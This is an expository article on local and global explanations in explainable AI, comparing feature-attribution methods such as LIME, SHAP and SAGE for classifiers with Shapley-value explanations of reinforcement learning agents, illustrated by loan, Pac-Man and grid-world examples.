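# Local and global explanations of supervised classifiers and reinforcement learning agents

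## Classifiers, agents and the two scopes of explanation

Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of opaque machine learning models understandable to people. Its explanations can be local or global. A local explanation gives the reason for one output, such as a refused loan or a move in a game. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. Researchers first developed this distinction for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and later applied it to reinforcement learning agents, which act repeatedly in an environment that their actions change. The distinction fits agents less well because each action is part of a longer course of behaviour.

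### A loan decision and a game of Pac-Man

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples. Suppose a bank holds records of 50,000 past loans. Each record lists features of the borrower (income, existing debts, years in the current job) and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the model's predicted labels match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The trained model is a fixed function, $y = f(x)$, that takes the features $x$ of a new applicant and returns a label $y$, which the bank uses to decide whether to lend. If $f$ is a neural network, its parameters can all be inspected, but there are too many for anyone to work out from them why an applicant was refused.

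A reinforcement learning agent learns without labels, by trying actions, receiving a number called the reward after each one, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more. Pac-Man is a common test case, in which the player steers a figure through a maze, eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, trained several agents on an Atari version of the game, and their set-up illustrates the standard terms. The *state* is the information the agent has at a given moment, here the last four screen frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. (A single frame would not show which way a ghost is moving.) The agent then picks one of nine *actions*, eight joystick directions or doing nothing, and the game repeats that action for four frames. The *reward* comes from the rise in the score over those frames. The *policy*, usually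 written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state; here a neural network computes it. A *trajectory* is the record of the states, actions and rewards of one game, in order.

Training aims at more than the next reward. Its target is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given moment $t$ on, with later rewards usually counted for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1}\, r_i$$

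Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. The *Q-value* of an action is the return to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ denotes the average over all random outcomes when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The network in the Pac-Man agents outputs one Q-value for each of the nine actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

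A small calculation shows how this affects behaviour. In the game, a pellet is worth 10 points, and a power pill is worth 50 and makes the ghosts edible for a while. The first ghost eaten is then worth 200. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent is at a junction. The path to the right has one pellet on each of the next three steps and then nothing, so its return is 10 + 9 + 8.1, or about 27. The path to the left has nothing for two steps, a power pill on the third and a ghost within reach on the fifth, so its return is 0.81 × 50 + 0.656 × 200, or about 172. The agent turns left, away from the nearest food, because that path has the higher return, most of which comes from the ghost five steps away.

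### One question about a case, one about the whole

Each kind of model invites a local and a global question.

| | Local question | Global question |
|---|---|---|
| Loan classifier | Why did the model refuse this applicant? | What does the model generally rely on? |
| Pac-Man agent | Why did the agent turn left here? | What is its strategy? |

For the refused loan applicant, a local explanation might be a feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to the refusal (Shapley values are the best-known kind). It might also be a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the application that would have led to approval. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) uses the loan case to show the appeal of counterfactuals, which tell the applicant what to change next time. A global explanation of the same classifier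 can be as simple as the average of the attributions for many thousands of applicants. The applicants are separate cases and their order doesn't affect the average, so the local and global explanations differ mainly in how many cases they cover.

The definitions for agents look parallel. Huber and colleagues define a local explanation as one that concerns a specific decision, and a global explanation as one that describes the overall policy, meaning the actions the agent takes in different regions of the state space. Global explanations can help viewers distinguish between agents. Huber and colleagues trained one agent on the ordinary score, one that earned reward only for power pills, and one that lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. All three play the same game with the same nine actions, and in a quiet corridor they may well make the same move. Explaining that move would not tell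 a viewer which agent was playing. A strategy summary, a short selection of an agent's behaviour chosen to convey its policy, is more likely to help the viewer identify it.

But the states an agent encounters, and how often it encounters them, depend on the policy being explained. An agent that avoids ghosts will seldom be next to one, so an average over the states it visits will contain little about what it does in that situation.

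### Four differences between explaining classifiers and explaining agents

Researchers can apply classifier explanation methods to an agent by treating the state as the input and the chosen action as the label, as Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Gajcin and Dusparic agree that the two problems look similar from the outside, since in both an opaque model takes in many features and produces a single output. Methods built for image classifiers and loan models can therefore produce an explanation of a Pac-Man move, but Gajcin and Dusparic name four differences between the problems that such an explanation ignores.

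They illustrate three of them with a small grid world. The agent must pick up a key of any colour, walk to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. The agent moves right, and a user asks why.

One answer is that it picked up the blue key some steps ago and is now on its way to the blue lock. An agent reaches a state only because earlier states and actions led there, whereas supervised learning treats its training examples as independent, so one applicant's file does not depend on the file before it. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, make the same point in statistical terms. Each action can change the next situation and all later rewards, which breaks the usual assumption that data points are drawn independently from one distribution. They give this as one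 reason why there was so little work on explaining agents at the time, along with delayed rewards and the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of many earlier actions led to a late reward.

Another answer is that the agent will reach a lock many steps later. A loan refusal depends only on the applicant's features and the model's parameters, but Gajcin and Dusparic argue that an agent's action can have causes in its past or its future. The left turn in Pac-Man is an example. A saliency map, which is a feature attribution drawn over an image, might highlight the power pill on the current screen, but it would not show that most of the expected return came from the ghost.

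It is unclear how much the past matters here. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state is a sufficient summary of everything before it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this property as the foundation of the theory. A policy of this type uses only the current state. If the state records that the agent holds a blue key, then "it holds a blue key" describes everything the policy used about the key. How the agent got the key may be what the user wanted to know, but it played no separate part in the computation. The future is harder to recover from the state. The Q-value combines all the rewards the agent can expect from an action into one number, and a score for each visible feature does not show which expected event made that number large.

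The remaining answer to the user's question is that the agent goes right, over the ice, because it puts speed above safety. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that explanations of agents need components that explanations of classifiers do without: goals, plans, trade-offs between objectives, and unexpected events. This is plausible, but these words need some care because a trained network seldom contains an explicit goal. Huber and colleagues contrast current agents in this respect with older planning systems, whose designers wrote the goals in explicitly. An apparent preference for speed can simply result from maximizing expected discounted reward. Suppose reaching the lock earns 100 points and the discount factor is 0.95. The lock is then worth about 81 points by a five-step route over one ice square and about 66 by a nine-step detour. If crossing the ice loses 50 points one time in ten, the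 expected loss is at most 5, and the short route is better. If it loses 50 points half the time, the detour is better. "It prefers speed to safety" is a fair summary of the first case and useful to someone watching, as long as they don't take it for a fixed trait of the agent.

The last difference is in the data available to the explainer. A classifier comes with a training set, and many explanation methods use it. Gajcin and Dusparic name counterfactual explanations and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around a single input. A reinforcement learning agent has no natural equivalent of a training set. The obvious substitute is a recording of the agent at work, such as the 10,000 steps of play that Huber and colleagues stored for each of their agents. But while the bank's loan records existed before the classifier, the agent's own policy produces the recording,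 so it holds few or no examples of the situations that the policy avoids.

### A policy, a sequence, an action

"It picked up the blue key earlier" is hard to classify as a local or global explanation. It goes beyond the state in which the agent moved right, so it is more than a local explanation in the classifier's sense. But it describes only this run, not the agent's general behaviour, since the agent might have picked up the red key in another run.

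*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 works by what they explain: the agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions between agent and environment, or a particular action in a given situation. Explanations of the policy are global, and explanations of a single action are local. Sequence-level explanations fall between the two and cover one run of connected decisions. One such method, EDGE, marks the moments in a lost game of Pong that mattered most for the defeat. Others compare the run's rewards with those of an alternative run in which one or more actions were different.

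Few researchers have worked on that middle target. Saulières counts 176 works at the level of the policy, 90 at the level of the action and 13 at the level of the sequence. Saulières suspects that researchers carried over a habit from classifiers, where explanation methods nearly always deal with one decision or with the whole model. The counts are rough, since some papers appear under more than one target. The policy count also includes at least 30 works that, by Saulières's own description, did not have explanation as their main purpose but happen to yield a readable policy or a readable model of the environment. Without those 30, works on the policy would still outnumber works on the sequence by about eleven to one. The survey covers papers only up to 2024.

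Milani and colleagues also divide explanations into three groups. Two of these match Saulières's, one covering the features behind single actions and the other covering long-term behaviour. Their middle group instead contains explanations that trace behaviour back to the agent's training experience, or to parts of the problem such as the reward function. These explanations show where a habit came from, which makes them useful for investigating a fault that arose during training. Saulières's division is more useful for explaining what happened in a particular run.

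The gap at the level of the sequence now matters in practice, because many of the systems now called agents are language models that carry out long tasks by calling software tools. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for these systems, between a fixed function from input to output and a trajectory whose success or failure belongs to the whole run. Feature attributions gave stable rankings on an ordinary classification task. On the agents' runs, the same methods could show which broad aspects of behaviour were associated with success on average, but they could not reliably find what had gone wrong in a given failed run, whereas checks on the step-by-step log could. These agents differ from a Pac-Man player in almost every technical respect, so the agreement suggests that the problem comes from acting in sequence and has little to do with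 the training method.

### Who is asking

A developer builds or tests the model and has access to its training data, its internals and many of its outputs. An end user uses the model or is subject to its decisions, but lacks that access. The bank's modelling team can run the classifier on all 50,000 old loans, change one feature at a time and compare the refusal rates of different groups, while the applicant sees one form and one letter. Similarly, the team that trained a driving agent can replay thousands of simulated journeys and read the Q-values at every junction, but passengers see only their own trips.

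Developers and end users also want different things from an explanation. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, developers need to verify a system before they release it, and in particular to catch a model that relies on spurious correlations. Non-expert users need reasons to trust the system, some assurance that its decision was fair, and advice on how to get a different one. Gajcin and Dusparic place experts who work with a system, such as doctors who use a diagnostic model, between these two groups. If people are classified by access, a doctor is also an end user, though a well-informed one.

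Most explanation methods have served developers. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) listed twelve kinds of explanation for agents and judged nine suitable only for developers, or for developers and experts. The three they judged suitable for every audience were strategy summaries and two kinds of contrastive explanation, which say why the agent did one thing and not another. Newer tools for language-model agents also tend to serve developers. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) found that existing work on these agents' logs focused mainly on debugging, monitoring and failure analysis. They add that the logs are often too long and complex for non-technical readers to understand. This unequal access underlies the claim that global explanations expose training bias, the unintended regularities that a model learns in training, to developers but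 not to end users.

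## Explaining one classification and summarising many

LIME and Shapley values, the two best-known ways to explain a single classification, are both feature attribution methods. Developers commonly average their attributions over many classifications to produce a global explanation, so any weakness in the local method carries over to the global one.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME is based on the idea that a classifier too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly near a single input. It can be used without access to the classifier's parameters, as long as the classifier can be run.

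Suppose a classifier has marked a product review as negative. LIME first represents the review as a list of the words in it, whatever encoding the classifier itself uses. (For an image it uses patches of similar pixels.) It then makes several thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted, and runs the classifier on every copy. Copies close to the original get a high weight and heavily cut ones a low weight. Finally it fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on the weighted copies. A large coefficient on "refund" means that deleting the word tends to lower the probability of "negative". In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

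$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

The term $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on $z$, an altered copy of the original $x$, and $z'$ lists the words kept in that copy. The distance between $x$ and $z$ is $D$, and the width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega$ rules out any $g$ with more than a chosen number of words.

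Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to read directly, each of which used at most ten features for any input. The explanations recovered more than 90% of these features. But a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the whole image, which no list of patches can express. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 analysis of LIME, warns that the fitting procedure has sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. Someone also has to choose $\sigma$, which has no obviously correct value.

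### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017) developed SHAP, a version for model predictions, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In SHAP, the participants are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

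A loan model predicts the probability of repayment from income and debts alone. Its average output is 0.70, and for one applicant it returns 0.30. With only this applicant's income known, the expected output is 0.60, and with only the debts known it is 0.65. If income comes first, it accounts for a change of −0.10 and debts for the remaining −0.30. If debts come first, they account for −0.05 and income for −0.35. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, −0.225 for income and −0.175 for debts, and they add up to the −0.40 difference from the average output. The order matters because low income and high debts together lower the output by much more than the sum of their separate effects.

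For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must sum to the output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual settings can violate the first and third conditions. Computing Shapley values exactly is slow in general because it involves every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million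 subsets. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, with weights chosen to recover the Shapley values. For decision-tree models, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced an exact method whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

### What an "unknown" feature is

A trained model cannot accept a blank, so $v(S)$ has to be an average of its outputs over values that the unknown features might take. There are two common ways to choose those values:

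$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional version takes the missing values only from people who match the applicant on the known features. The marginal version, which many papers call interventional, takes them from anyone in the data.

The conditional and marginal versions agree when the features are independent. When they aren't, each version has a drawback. Suppose a model uses annual income and ignores monthly income, which is also in the data. Under the conditional version, each gets half the credit because each figure can be calculated from the other. The marginal version correctly gives monthly income no credit, but it also combines one person's age with another's job history, so it may run the model on a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The model's output for that combination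 affects the score even though no such person was in the training data.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value, and set the top features to the population mean one at a time. Applicants can't change some of these features, such as age, but changing them in the data tests whether the ranking found what the model relies on. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional one spread credit to features that the model hardly used. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. There the aim was to learn about the genes rather than the particular model, and the conditional values recovered more of the 40.

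Researchers still disagree about how to define $v$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says this is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and cites firm recommendations on both sides. The marginal version is easier to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a decision tree and a finite dataset, marginal values can be computed in polynomial time, while computing conditional values is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless P = NP.

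Neither version is purely local. *VARSHAP* (2025) points out that SHAP usually fills in missing values from the whole dataset. An applicant can therefore get different SHAP scores from two models that behave identically for everyone similar to the applicant but differently for other people.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input with a different label instead of scores. Bassan, Huang and Katz note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) that if "nearby" means that few features change, finding the nearest counterfactual is the same as finding the smallest set of features whose change can flip the label. The same applicant can get different advice if distance is measured another way.

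### From many cases to a global explanation

The most common global explanation of a classifier ranks its features by their mean absolute attribution,

$$\bar\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\bigl|\phi_i(x)\bigr|$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs. The absolute value is necessary. With conditional filling-in, every feature's signed scores average to exactly zero over the data, because the scores measure departures from the average output.

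A high mean absolute score shows that a feature moves the output, but it may move it in the wrong direction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, therefore applied the Shapley formula to the model's expected loss, the average penalty for its errors. In their method, SAGE, $v(S)$ is the amount by which knowing the features in $S$ reduces that loss. A feature's SAGE value equals the average, over all cases, of its Shapley values for each case's loss. *Explainable AI for Trees* uses these per-case values to examine a model that predicts how long hospital procedures last, after deliberately swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the part of the loss attributed to the room feature changed clearly when the swap began.

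Another approach is to train a surrogate model, often a small decision tree, on the opaque model's outputs. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, did this for a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. Their algorithm generated new inputs and labelled them with the forest to keep the tree from overfitting a small sample. A tree can show that debts matter only below a certain income, which a ranking of features cannot. But the tree has to agree closely with the original model before it can be interpreted in its place, a condition that *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) repeats. Even a tree that matches the bank's model for 98% of applicants may disagree with it about every member of some small group.

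A developer can also look at a few well-chosen cases, each with its local explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues' selection method, SP-LIME, gives each feature an importance based on the feature's scores across all cases. It then repeatedly adds the case whose explanation covers the most important set of features not yet covered, until it reaches the number of cases the developer is willing to read. This greedy procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In simulated tests, it helped users choose the better of two classifiers more often than random selection did, especially when they could see only a few cases.

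### Why the average is well defined

An average requires a distribution. For the loan classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of applicants, which the bank can estimate from its files. A stricter classifier would change the labels but not the applicants already on file. The mean absolute attribution is therefore well defined, and a larger sample estimates it better. The Pac-Man agents have no distribution that is independent of the agent in this way. Over several years, a bank's classifier can also affect who applies, since people who expect a refusal may stop applying, but the average over any given file remains well defined.

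A feature with a near-zero average SHAP value may still matter to the model. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function that depends on a feature whose marginal Shapley value is zero at every point in the data. Computing marginal Shapley values also involves evaluating the function at feature combinations that never occur, and they chose its values there so that the feature's contributions cancelled. They proved that shuffling each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the scores ensures that a near-zero average does justify dropping the feature.

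### A feature that matters to one applicant in a hundred

Suppose 1% of applicants have a past bankruptcy on record, and this lowers their score by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Not having one raises the score of the other 99% by about 0.009. (A linear model with a weight of −0.909 on a yes-or-no bankruptcy feature gives these marginal Shapley values.) Among 10,000 applicants, the 100 with a bankruptcy lose 90 in total and the other 9,900 gain 90 in total, so the signed mean is zero. The mean absolute value is 180 divided by 10,000, or 0.018.

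Suppose that owning a home raises the score by 0.1 for half the applicants, and that not owning one lowers it by 0.1 for the other half. The mean absolute contribution of home ownership is then 0.1, so it ranks far above bankruptcy. Yet with a cut-off of 0.5, home ownership changes the decision only for applicants whose score would otherwise be within 0.1 of the cut-off, whereas a bankruptcy lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.05. A developer who reads the ranking from the top may never reach the feature that decides the outcome for these 100 people.

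Averaging the loss raises the importance of the rare feature. A feature's SAGE value is the variance of its contribution if the loss is squared error, the features are independent and the model's predictions are right on average. This variance is about 0.008 for bankruptcy and 0.010 for home ownership. The two are close because squaring gives more weight to large effects. *Regional Explanations* (2026) gives another reason to prefer variance-based global values. They have a clear meaning as shares of the output's variance, whereas it is less clear what local Shapley values measure.

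The pattern also occurs in real data. In a model of mortality risk, *Explainable AI for Trees* found medical tests that had low average importance but greatly affected the predicted risk for particular people. The paper recommends a plot with one dot per person, which keeps these rare effects visible.

### Interviews with developers

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) studied how developers use these averages. The researchers first interviewed ten experienced users of explanation tools in the summer of 2020. The interviews weren't specifically about global rankings, but all ten users said they used the mean absolute ranking somewhere in their work. Some already knew that it undervalues rare features with large effects.

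Seven of the ten returned for the main study, where each used two notebooks to examine a model. Four saw a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, and three saw a model of mortality risk. The first notebook had the usual ranking, along with plots of every feature's scores. The second added rankings by three other statistics: the range of a feature's scores, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and how often the feature was among the top three for an individual. With each notebook, participants described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist, and how they would start to debug it.

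The rankings differed substantially. In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, which a few extreme cases had widened. Capital gain had a much higher mean than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43), yet it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, against 34% for hours. The bankruptcy feature's apparent importance would also depend heavily on the statistic used. Its range is about 0.91, against 0.2 for home ownership, but the range between its 5th and 95th percentiles is zero because only 1% of applicants have the large negative score.

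Five of the seven participants looked for features on which the rankings disagreed and investigated them further. One examined the blood pressure feature and found patients with a diastolic pressure below 20, probably a data error. Participants also became less sure that they understood the model. The researchers had hoped for this, because the first notebook had led most participants to concentrate on three to five features. Participants' main complaint was the time it would take to compare several rankings.

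This is weak evidence that the additional rankings improve understanding. Only seven people took part, all experienced, and each interview lasted about an hour. Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so some of the new doubts may have come from taking a second look. But the first notebook already had plots of the full distribution of scores, and these had not prevented overconfidence.

Practice seems to have changed little since. *φ-Table* (2025) still describes the common global format as a ranking by size, without direction or uncertainty. Yet *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a review of business research that used SHAP or LIME, found that 97.8% of the papers took the scores to show the strength of a feature's influence, and 75.4% took them to show its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used internal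 features of a language model to test what averaging loses. Across 100 sentences, scores computed for the individual sentence predicted the direction of a feature's effect better than averaged scores did. They were no better at ranking features by importance once the comparison covered only the features active in that sentence.

### When the global question is harder to compute

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) uses computational complexity theory to compare local and global explanations, which it defines as strict logical statements. A set of features is locally sufficient for an applicant if fixing the applicant's values for those features guarantees the label, whatever values the other features take. It is globally sufficient if this holds for every possible applicant. A necessary feature belongs to every sufficient set, and a redundant feature can be removed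 from any sufficient set without making it insufficient.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient set | Global harder | Local harder | Local harder |
| Check whether a feature is necessary | Both easy | Both easy | Global harder |
| Check whether a feature is redundant | Both hard | Local harder | Local harder |
| Count how often fixed features preserve the label | Both hard | Both easy | Both hard |

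For a linear model, each feature's exact contribution to one applicant's score follows from its weight and value, so it is easy to find the smallest set of features sufficient for that applicant's classification. Finding the smallest global set is hard because the same features must be sufficient for every applicant. For trees and neural networks, the global set is easier to find than the local one because one input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets, while the whole model has only one. The global task is still hard for neural networks. These results concern worst-case computing time, and an explanation that is quick to compute may still be difficult to understand.

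The strict global set has an advantage over an average, because it must include bankruptcy if that feature changes even one decision. For the same reason, it may include nearly every feature, and then it explains little. Bassan, Huang and Katz studied a looser version, in which the fixed features must preserve the label only with a certain probability, averaged over all inputs. They proved that, for any polynomial-time model and a finite dataset, a global set from which no feature can be removed can be found in polynomial time. Finding the local equivalent is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. Averaging makes the global search faster, but it again allows the explanation to miss a feature that rarely changes a decision. If the features are independent, replacing an applicant's bankruptcy record with a random one alters it less than 2% of the time, so a set that has to preserve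 95% of labels can leave bankruptcy out.

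## Explaining one action by what the agent observes

Attribution methods built for classifiers also work on a policy, with the state as the input and the probability or Q-value of an action as the output. Grad-CAM, for example, draws a saliency map from the inner layers of an image network without retraining or changing the network. Saulières describes several studies that apply it to agents.

Such a method shows which parts of the state the network's output depended on. That explains most of a loan refusal, because the output is the decision. But a feature can determine which action an agent takes without affecting how well the agent does. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, therefore use separate Shapley values to explain behaviour (the action), outcomes (the return it leads to) and predictions (estimates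 of that return, made by the agent or an observer). Earlier studies had applied the SHAP software to agents' policies and value estimates, but according to Beechey and colleagues, none explained the return.

### What the agent would do if it knew less

As with a classifier, Shapley values require a number for every possible set $C$ of known features. For an agent, this number is the action probability, the return or the prediction. To calculate it, one must define what the agent would do if it knew only the features in $C$.

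For the action, Beechey and colleagues use an average over the agent's own experience:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C)=\sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Here $s$ is the state being explained, $s_C$ is its known features, and $\pi(s',a)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s'$. The *steady-state distribution* $p^{\pi}$ is how often an agent following the policy is in each state. The formula averages the probability of the action over all states that match the current one on the known features, weighting each state by how often the agent is in it. Among all policies that use only the features in $C$, this average is the closest to the original policy in mean squared error.

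One alternative is to train a new agent on the reduced set of features, but its behaviour might reveal little about the original agent, especially if the original was far from optimal. Another is to feed the policy a special value that means "unknown", but there is no reason to expect a network to treat the value that way if it never appeared in training.

The prediction has the same form. If $\hat v^{\pi}(s')$ is the predicted return from state $s'$, then

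$$\hat v_s^{\pi}(C)=\sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\hat v^{\pi}(s')$$

The return needs a different treatment because it depends on what the agent actually does. An agent that knows less may act differently, and the new action may lead to different rewards. The definition is

$$\tilde v_s^{\pi}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\,G_t\mid s_t=s\,\right],\qquad \mu(s_t,a)=\begin{cases}\tilde\pi_s^a(C) & \text{if } s_t=s\\ \pi(s_t,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

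The modified policy $\mu$ acts on partial information whenever the agent is in the state being explained. In all other states, it is the original policy with every feature visible. If features were hidden in those states too, the loss of return would combine the value of knowing them in the explained state with the value of knowing them at every later step, so the explanation would not be specific to that state.

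### Two junctions

The main example in Beechey and colleagues' paper is a self-driving car that follows road signs to its destination. The state has two features, the direction and the distance shown on the sign. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles. The car turns right and reaches a second junction, where the sign points left and shows 2 miles. It turns left and arrives. Each action subtracts 1 point and arrival adds 10, without discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would also lead to the destination by an equally long route, but a right turn at the second would lead off the map and end the journey.

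The car is at each junction half the time, so $p^{\pi}$ is 0.5 for both. The table gives the value of each quantity for every set of known features. Direction and distance contribute equally throughout, so the last column applies to both.

| | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Contribution of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction: probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
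| First junction: return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First junction: predicted return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Second junction: return | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | +2.5 |
| Second junction: predicted return | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | +0.25 |

The car turns right at the first junction. If neither the arrow nor the distance is known, the car could be at either junction, so the average probability of turning right is 0.5. A right arrow and a distance of 10 miles each occur only at the first junction, so knowing either one raises the probability to 1. Whichever feature is revealed first therefore adds 0.5, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature contributes 0.25.

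The sign contributes nothing to the return at the first junction, since a car that guessed would still get 8. At the second junction, a car that guessed would average 4, because half the time it would turn left and get 9, and half the time it would leave the map and get −1. The sign therefore contributes 5 points there, 2.5 for each feature.

This also shows why the definition hides features in only one state. If the car could not see any signs anywhere, then after turning right at the first junction it would have to guess at the second, and its expected return from the start would fall from 8 to 3. The explanation would then attribute to the first sign 5 points that are due to the second.

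The contributions to the prediction describe what an observer learns from the sign. An observer who doesn't know the car's position expects 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. The first sign shows that the car is still far away, which lowers the estimate by 0.5, and the second shows that it is close, which raises the estimate by 0.5. The −0.25 at the first junction therefore doesn't mean that the sign made things worse for the car.

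### When the prediction and the return disagree

In noughts and crosses, the two can differ completely. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw. A draw is worth 0 and a loss −1. The opponent has two noughts in a line, and the agent loses unless it marks the bottom-centre square. The features are the nine squares, each empty or holding a nought or a cross.

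All nine contributions to the prediction are zero, because the expected return is 0 from every position the agent reaches and no square helps to predict it. The contributions to the return are not zero, and the largest come from the opponent's two noughts. If those two squares were hidden, the agent would average what it does in all positions that match the other seven. The right move is elsewhere in some of these positions, so the agent might not block the noughts and could lose.

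Several of the earlier studies applied SHAP to the agent's value function, so they explained a prediction. Anyone who read such an explanation as describing how the agent plays would conclude that no square matters in this position, even though one wrong move loses the game.

The opposite error is to credit a feature with influencing the predicted return when it has no effect on the return the agent gets. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a two-by-two grid with the goal to the north, where the best move from every square is north. The return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's position predicts 8.5. For an agent in the lower row, the row coordinate contributes −0.5 to the prediction. But the agent would go north whatever it knew, so the coordinate contributes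 nothing to the return.

In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the same clue can make contributions of opposite sign. The code has two letters, each A or B, and each wrong guess costs 1 point. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. This clue contributes positively to the agent's next guess and to its return, because it rules out BB. It contributes negatively to the prediction, because it leaves two possible codes, AB and BA, and so an expected return of −0.5. Learning that neither letter was right would have identified the code at once.

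These values need careful interpretation. In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues correct a mistake in their earlier work, which had swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a taxi-driving task and interpreted the swapped values. They also warn that the values do not show causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning.

### The policy supplies its own reference

An agent's only records come from running its own policy, so that policy's steady-state distribution is the obvious source of values for unknown features. Using it also keeps the explanation specific to this agent, because it compares what the agent does in this state with what it does in general.

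The size of a contribution therefore depends on how often the agent takes that action overall. Suppose the car's route had ten junctions and it turned right at nine of them. The probability of turning right would be 0.9 if no features were known, so the sign at a right-hand junction could contribute at most 0.1 in total, against 0.5 in the two-junction example. The driver would need the sign just as much. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) found an extreme case in *ReShap*, a study of Atari agents. They trained three agents on Ms. Pac-Man with different algorithms, and one agent took the same action throughout the recorded games. Its feature attributions were negligible, which is correct by this definition because the agent never departed from its average behaviour, but a developer would still want to know why it never did anything else.

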